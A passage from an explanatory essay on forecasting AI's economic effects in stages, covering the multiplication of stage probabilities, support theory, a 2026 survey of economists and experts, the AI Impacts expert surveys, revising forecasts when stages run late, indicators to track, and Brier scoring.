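The third is a reluctance to give high probabilities. Suppose an outcome really has a 90% chance and someone divides it into 24 steps. If they give each step 95%, the product is only 29%. Each step would need 99.6% for the product to be 90%, and few people are comfortable giving such a high probability to anything uncertain. A person who wants to make an outcome look unlikely therefore has a reason to add more steps.

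Yudkowsky, who had criticised Kaufman's estimate of the chance that frozen bodies can be revived, concluded that nobody should use the method. Kaufman disagreed, pointing out that people commonly estimate how many prospects will become customers by multiplying the shares who get through each step, and that this works much better than guessing the total. He conceded that it is hard to fully imagine the earlier stages having succeeded, and that this is a reason to trust such forecasts less. His own first attempt also had so many categories of "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure.

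### How splitting an event changes its probability

Kaufman's trouble with "other" problems fits a finding from psychology. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. In their theory:

judged probability = support for the event ÷ (support for the event + support for the alternative)

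Support is how strong the evidence for an event seems to the person judging it. Describing an event in more detail usually increases its support. For example, "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" brings more deaths to mind than "natural causes", although both cover the same deaths. Experiments confirmed that listing the parts of an event raises its judged probability and that listing the parts of the alternative lowers it. *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses* (Brenner and Koehler, 1999) examines the reverse process, in which lumping several alternatives together makes them seem less well supported.

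Each stage in a forecast is a point where the project could fail, and listing the stages can lower a forecaster's estimate of success. Suppose a forecaster assigns support of 6 to a robot's success and 4 to its failure, which gives a 60% chance of success. A list of stages then reminds the forecaster that money could run out, gears could be in short supply and customers could refuse to buy. If that raises the support for failure to 6, the judged chance of success falls to 50%, although the forecaster has learned nothing new.

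Listing ways to succeed can instead make an estimate too high. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one works, so an advocate of fast progress can raise the total by inventing routes. Experience does not remove the problem. In an experiment with 32 men experienced in planning searches for missing people, those who first thought through five ways the person could have left the search area then raised their estimate of the chance that the person had left.

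The effect doesn't always go in the same direction. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports some cases in which the parts added up to more than the whole and others in which they added up to less. A forecaster therefore can't correct for it by adding a fixed amount to every answer. A better check is to list the ways to succeed as carefully as the ways to fail, and see whether the probabilities of success and failure add up to 100%.

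### When multiplication is sound

The chance that several things all happen is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. This rule gives a good forecast when every stage is required and each probability assumes that the earlier stages succeeded.

Drug approval meets both conditions. The 7.9% chance that a drug entering trials wins approval is the product of the success rates for the three phases and the regulator's review. Researchers calculated each rate using only drugs that had reached that phase, so nobody has to imagine a drug's earlier success. The same is true when an online shop counts how many visitors put something in a basket and how many of those pay. Multiplying the rates gives an average for the group, and a particular drug's chance may be much higher or lower.

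The ten conditions for 2043 have no such record behind them. Without one, a forecaster can reduce the risk of error by merging stages that share a cause, such as algorithms and running costs, and estimating them as one. If merging ten stages into four raises the answer from under 1% to 10%, the original forecast depended on the number of stages, and the forecaster should find out which estimates didn't account for success at earlier stages.

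For most questions about AI's effects, forecasters should multiply the stages' probabilities only to estimate whether the outcome ever happens. Robots that miss a deadline by a year are delayed, and counting them as a failure discards most of what the forecaster knows about the lags. For the four-stage robot, multiplying the probabilities gives a 66% chance of eventual success. If it does succeed and the lags are independent, adding the lags gives a range of 6.5 to 13.5 years.

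## Asking forecasters, revising the forecast and scoring it

When a stage has no useful history, the forecaster can ask experts to estimate it. It is better to ask about one stage at a time, assuming the earlier ones have finished. For example, the forecaster could ask, "If robots can pick unfamiliar goods as cheaply and reliably as people by 2030, what share of large warehouses will use them by 2035?" A robotics researcher can estimate the chance that the condition is met, and someone who runs warehouses can estimate the share. A question such as "When will AI raise economic growth to 5%?" is a poor start because the answer mixes a view about AI with a view about the economy.

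The forecaster also needs an answer for the case where the condition fails:

chance of the outcome = chance the condition is met × chance of the outcome if it is + chance the condition fails × chance of the outcome if it does

Suppose an expert gives the robots a 60% chance of existing by 2030. She thinks there is a 70% chance that half of large warehouses will use them by 2035 if they exist by 2030, and a 10% chance if they don't. These answers imply a 46% chance overall that half of large warehouses will use them by 2035. If she says 25% when asked for that chance directly, her answers conflict, and the forecaster can ask her which one she would change.

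A conditional forecast combines the effect of the condition with the effects of whatever tends to accompany it. If good robots exist by 2030, investors have probably also spent heavily on robot factories, which would speed up adoption too. A government that wants to know what its own decisions would change has to ask forecasters about those decisions. Sarma and colleagues recommend such questions because an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't tell whether a policy would change that chance.

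### Economists, AI experts and superforecasters

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used conditional questions to separate views about AI from views about its effects. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the survey with academic economists between October 2025 and February 2026. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

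Everyone first forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050 based on what they expected of AI. They then assigned probabilities to three scenarios for AI in 2030 and forecast the economy again under each. The table shows part of each scenario and the economists' answers. The last column, from InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*, shows the share of adults working or looking for work, which was 62.6% in 2025.

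| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Probability | Labour force participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance coding jobs that take a person a day; unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% | 59.2% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance coding jobs that take five days; drive anywhere people can | 47% | 57.0% |
| Rapid | Surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks; help in any home or factory | 14% | 55.0% |

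The other groups gave similar probabilities. Irving Wladawsky-Berger, who writes about technology and the economy, reports that AI experts gave the rapid scenario a 16% chance, superforecasters 13% and the public 18%.

The economists' answers about participation are consistent. Weighting their forecasts for the three scenarios by the probability of each scenario gives 57.6%, close to the 58% they forecast without any scenario. This is only a rough check, because the forecasts are medians and the probabilities are averages.

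Their growth forecasts are modest. When no scenario was specified, the median economist expected GDP to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. In the rapid scenario, the median forecast for GDP growth was 3.3% in 2030 and 3.5% in 2050, with TFP growth rising from 1% to 2.5% and unemployment from 4% to 6%. Growth of 3.5% would make the economy about 25% larger in 2050 than growth of 2.5%. The economists attributed about half of the fall in participation, or 10 million jobs, to AI.

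They were much less sure about the rapid scenario. Their 80% range for growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%, and even 7% is below the double-digit growth that some people in the AI industry expect.

#### Why they expect modest effects

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, describes the economists' written reasons for their forecasts. Some cited the slow payoff from earlier general-purpose technologies, bottlenecks in sectors that depend on human labour, or the time it takes to build power stations and data centres. Others expected an ageing population, less immigration, trade wars and political instability to offset part of the gain from AI. Several doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth. The 20% of respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 instead expected AI to bring major scientific breakthroughs.

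Slow diffusion can explain the forecasts for 2030 better than those for 2050. By 2050 the AI systems in the rapid scenario would be 20 years old. Karger and colleagues also told respondents to count a capability only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today, so most of the delay between a demonstration and a useful product would be over. An economist who still expects 3.5% growth in 2050 must expect a very long delay, a limit on how much AI can add, or something else that slows growth.

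A forecaster who uses these answers should count the remaining lags from the arrival of a cheap, reliable system. Counting from the first laboratory demonstration would leave out the time needed to develop a product.

#### What the experts disagree about

Cunningham had argued that economists and AI researchers disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by measuring how much of the variation in long-run forecasts came from giving the scenarios different probabilities and how much came from expecting different effects within the same scenario. Different expected effects accounted for most of the variation. Experts also disagreed more within groups than between them.

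This supports spending more effort on the later stages, but the calculation doesn't fully separate disagreement about AI progress from disagreement about its effects. The scenarios stop at 2030, so two economists who both assume the rapid scenario could disagree about growth in 2050 because they expect different progress in AI after 2030. The calculation would count that as a disagreement about effects.

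### A 69-year gap that is not an adoption lag

Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. It has also asked about the full automation of labour, when machines will be able to do the same for every occupation. The table shows the year by which each event has a 50% chance of happening, according to the combined answers. The first three rows come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, and the last from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

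| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The survey's definitions of both events include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Unless respondents ignored it, the 69-year gap between the events includes none of the time employers would need to put the machines to work. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless attribute the gap to this delay, saying that full automation of labour requires economic deployment.

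Any real technical lag should also be short, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Grace and colleagues found the gap surprising and wrote that they did not know what caused it.

They did identify differences between the questions. Respondents who were asked about full automation had to start by estimating when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. That may have drawn their attention to the hardest cases, as support theory would predict. Also, only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

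A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year by which an event would have a 50% chance of happening, and others for the chance that it would happen by a given year. A 50% chance of machines being better than people at every task was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 years away with the second. Results can also depend on how researchers combine the answers. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announces a new analysis by Tom Adamczewski, with open code that lets others check this.

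Researchers answered the 2024 survey in December of that year, but AI Impacts did not publish the figures until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio, about 10% of the people invited replied, and staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less.

A survey could measure the adoption lag by asking a random half of its respondents when machines will be able to do the work, and the other half when employers will have handed it to machines. The two questions would have to be identical in every other way.

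### Revising the forecast when a stage ends

When a stage finishes, its actual duration replaces the estimate, and the estimates for the remaining stages may change too. For the warehouse robot, product testing had a mean lag of two years, and the whole path had a mean of 10. If testing takes three years and the lags are independent, the other estimates stay the same and the expected total becomes 11 years.

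If the lags are fully correlated, the delay is much worse news. Three years is one standard deviation above the mean for testing, so every later stage should also take one standard deviation longer than its mean. Financing then takes 1.5 years, manufacture 4.5 and adoption 6, for a total of 15. For correlations in between:

increase in a later lag = correlation × (its standard deviation ÷ the finished stage's standard deviation) × the delay

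With a correlation of 0.5, the expected total is 13 years. By the same rule, if testing takes only one year, the expected total falls to 9 years with independent lags and to 5 with fully correlated ones.

The forecaster should choose the correlation after finding out why the stage was late. A delay caused by a fire at the test warehouse is almost no evidence of how long adoption will take. If the cause was a gripper that keeps wearing out, a higher correlation is justified, because the same fault may also force changes on the production line and put customers off.

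When a stage runs late, the delay is evidence that the forecast date should be revised, even before the stage finishes. If testing is still going on after three years, its expected length is already about 3.5 years, assuming a normal curve. The expected total is then 11.5 years if the lags are independent and 17.6 years if they are fully correlated.

New research can also change an input to the forecast before any stage ends. *TasteVal* (2026) measured how well AI systems judge which experiments are worth running, and found that Claude Opus 5.5 beat human experts by a factor of 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. Putting this estimate and its recent trend into the AI Futures Project's model moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. The researchers call the substitution naive, because it assumes that their short, easily checked tasks represent real AI research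 and that the trend will continue. The revision changes only when the capability is expected to arrive, not the lags that follow it.

### Indicators to watch

The table lists one or two suggested indicators for each stage. Some measure AI in general, so a forecaster interested in one product should replace them with figures for that product where possible. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) compiles American data on prices, jobs and productivity.

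| Stage | Indicator | Source | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Time horizons at 50% and 80% success | METR | After some major model releases |
| Product testing | Driverless taxi rides in California | Companies' filings with the state regulator | Quarterly |
| Financing | Capital spending and operating cash flow of the largest cloud companies | Company accounts | Quarterly |
| Manufacture | Prices of electronic components | BLS | Monthly |
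| Manufacture | Robots delivered to customers | Manufacturers' accounts, where published | Quarterly or yearly |
| Public acceptance | Data centre projects blocked or delayed | Data Center Watch | Quarterly |
| Adoption | Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | Census Bureau | Every two weeks |
| Adoption | Working hours in which generative AI helped | Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey of workers | Quarterly |
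| Measured effects | Output per hour | BLS | Quarterly, with later revisions |
| Measured effects | Employment of young workers in occupations that use AI heavily | BLS | Monthly |

A forecaster can set a test for each indicator in advance. For example, the adoption curves fitted to the Census figures predicted that 26% to 29% of firms would use AI in July 2027. A reading well below 26% would count against all of the curves, although the Bureau's new wording would make the comparison less certain.

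Capability indicators lose their usefulness fastest. Sarma and colleagues note that AI systems often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release. They recommend tracking several imperfect measures together, and warn that a yearly review would be too slow if AI changed radically in the late 2020s.

### Scoring a forecast

A common way to score a probability is the Brier score:

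score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives the warehouse robots a 14% chance of reaching their target within seven years, and another gives 27%. If the robots miss the date, the forecasters score 0.02 and 0.07. If the robots make it, they score 0.74 and 0.53. One event can't show who is the better forecaster, so the scores are useful only when averaged over many questions.

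Staged forecasts can be scored sooner, because an early stage such as product testing might end eight years before the final outcome. Scoring each stage also reveals errors that cancel out. If testing takes two years longer than expected and adoption takes two years less, the forecast of the final date will be correct even though both estimates were wrong. Conditional forecasts should be scored only if their condition is met. If AI in 2030 matches the moderate scenario, nobody will be able to score the economists' growth forecasts for the rapid one.

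### Are staged forecasts more accurate?

The best reason to expect an improvement is that errors in the separate parts can partly cancel. Whether they do depends on how well people estimate those parts, which psychologists and forecasting researchers have studied for decades.

#### Experiments on splitting estimates

In the 1970s J. Scott Armstrong and two colleagues found that people often estimated unfamiliar quantities better by splitting them into parts. For example, someone who doesn't know how many haircuts Americans buy in a year can estimate the population and the number of haircuts per person, then multiply.

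Donald MacGregor and Armstrong tested the limits of this advantage in *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994). In experiments with 280 people and 10 problems, splitting helped when the answer was a very large number that people were very unsure of. On other problems it often made estimates worse. The participants estimated existing quantities by multiplying the parts, so the result may not carry over to future dates. If it does, splitting should help with a question such as how many robots the world will make in 2035. It may not help with estimating a lag of about ten years, which is uncertain but not extremely large.

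Experiments on estimating time are closer to a staged forecast. Kruger and Evans (2004) asked people how long everyday jobs would take, such as formatting a document or preparing food. Those who first listed the parts of the job gave longer estimates, which reduced the usual tendency to underestimate. Jørgensen (2004) observed seven teams of software professionals who estimated one project as a whole and another by adding up its activities. Whole-project estimates were accurate only when the team could recall a very similar finished project.

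Jørgensen's study was small, and all these jobs took far less time than a technology takes to spread. Still, it suggests that forecasters should start from the total length of a past case if one closely matches the whole path, and otherwise estimate the stages and add them up. Doing both would show whether the two totals disagree.

#### Track records of technology forecasts

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright reviewed the list in 2002 and found that fewer than half had arrived in time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications had. Fye and colleagues (2013) scored a much broader set of technology forecasts and found that quantitative forecasts were more accurate than those based on judgement, and short-range forecasts more accurate than long-range ones. Predicted dates were about as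 likely to be too late as too early.

Neither review compared forecasts with and without stages. Fye and colleagues' results indirectly support estimating lags from data and revising a forecast as the remaining time shortens.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has one of the best-documented individual forecasting records. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI, robots and space travel, and he has reviewed them every January since. He predicted some technologies in stages. For a robot that can find its way around almost any American home, he predicted a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. In his January 2026 scorecard he concluded that his predictions had held up well but had been slightly too optimistic overall.

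Brooks scores his own predictions, and many of them give only an earliest date. Such a prediction fails if the event happens before that date, but not if it happens much later or never, so it favours a forecaster who expects slow progress. His record is evidence that long delays between a demonstration and a product were common in robotics, but weaker evidence that he could have predicted how long they would be.

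The AI Futures Project has graded the first part of its scenario *AI 2027*. In early 2026 it estimated that the quantities it had predicted for 2025 were advancing at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of its other predictions were on schedule. At 65% of the pace, two years of the scenario would take about three. But by November the project had published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites, so one year's grade was evidently not enough to settle the date. The predictions for 2025 were also mostly about AI and the companies that make it, so their accuracy is weak evidence about the scenario's later effects on society.

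#### Capability forecasts against adoption forecasts

Experts have sometimes been far too cautious about AI capabilities. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI an average chance of 2.3% of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. We can't infer from this test of ability whether the same people would have been too cautious about adoption.

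*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a newer project in which the institute regularly surveys the public and computer scientists, economists and other experts about AI. The surveys could eventually show which stages people forecast best. According to Portfolio, the experts expected generative AI to help with 18% of American working hours by 2030, and the public expected 10%.

Nobody can score those answers yet, but the survey of workers gives an early indication. The share of hours was 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. It will reach about 12% at the end of 2030 if it keeps rising by as many percentage points a year as it has since 2024, or about 19% if it keeps growing by the same percentage each year. The public's forecast is below both figures, while the experts' forecast requires growth to stay close to the faster path. A fair comparison between forecasts of what AI can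 do and forecasts of how many people use it would ask both questions about the same technology over the same number of years.

#### A direct test

None of these experiments and scorecards had people forecast the same AI outcome both with and without stages. To compare the methods, researchers could randomly assign forecasters to groups and give every group the same background information. One group would forecast only the final outcome. A second would estimate each lag, the correlations between the lags and the chance that each stage never finishes, and a computer would combine these estimates into a forecast of the final outcome. A third could forecast only the final outcome but spend as much time on it as the second group spends on the stages, since extra thought might improve a forecast by itself.

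The researchers would need many outcomes of different kinds. A hundred forecasts about AI in 2035 could all be wrong for the same reason, such as a financial crash, and would then count as little more than one test. Sarma and colleagues say the field has too few resolved forecasts to check how well its methods are calibrated. Researchers could get faster results from outcomes one or two years away, such as whether a product launched in one city reaches ten. That would test how well people combine short lags, but researchers would still have to wait to score forecasts of changes that take decades.
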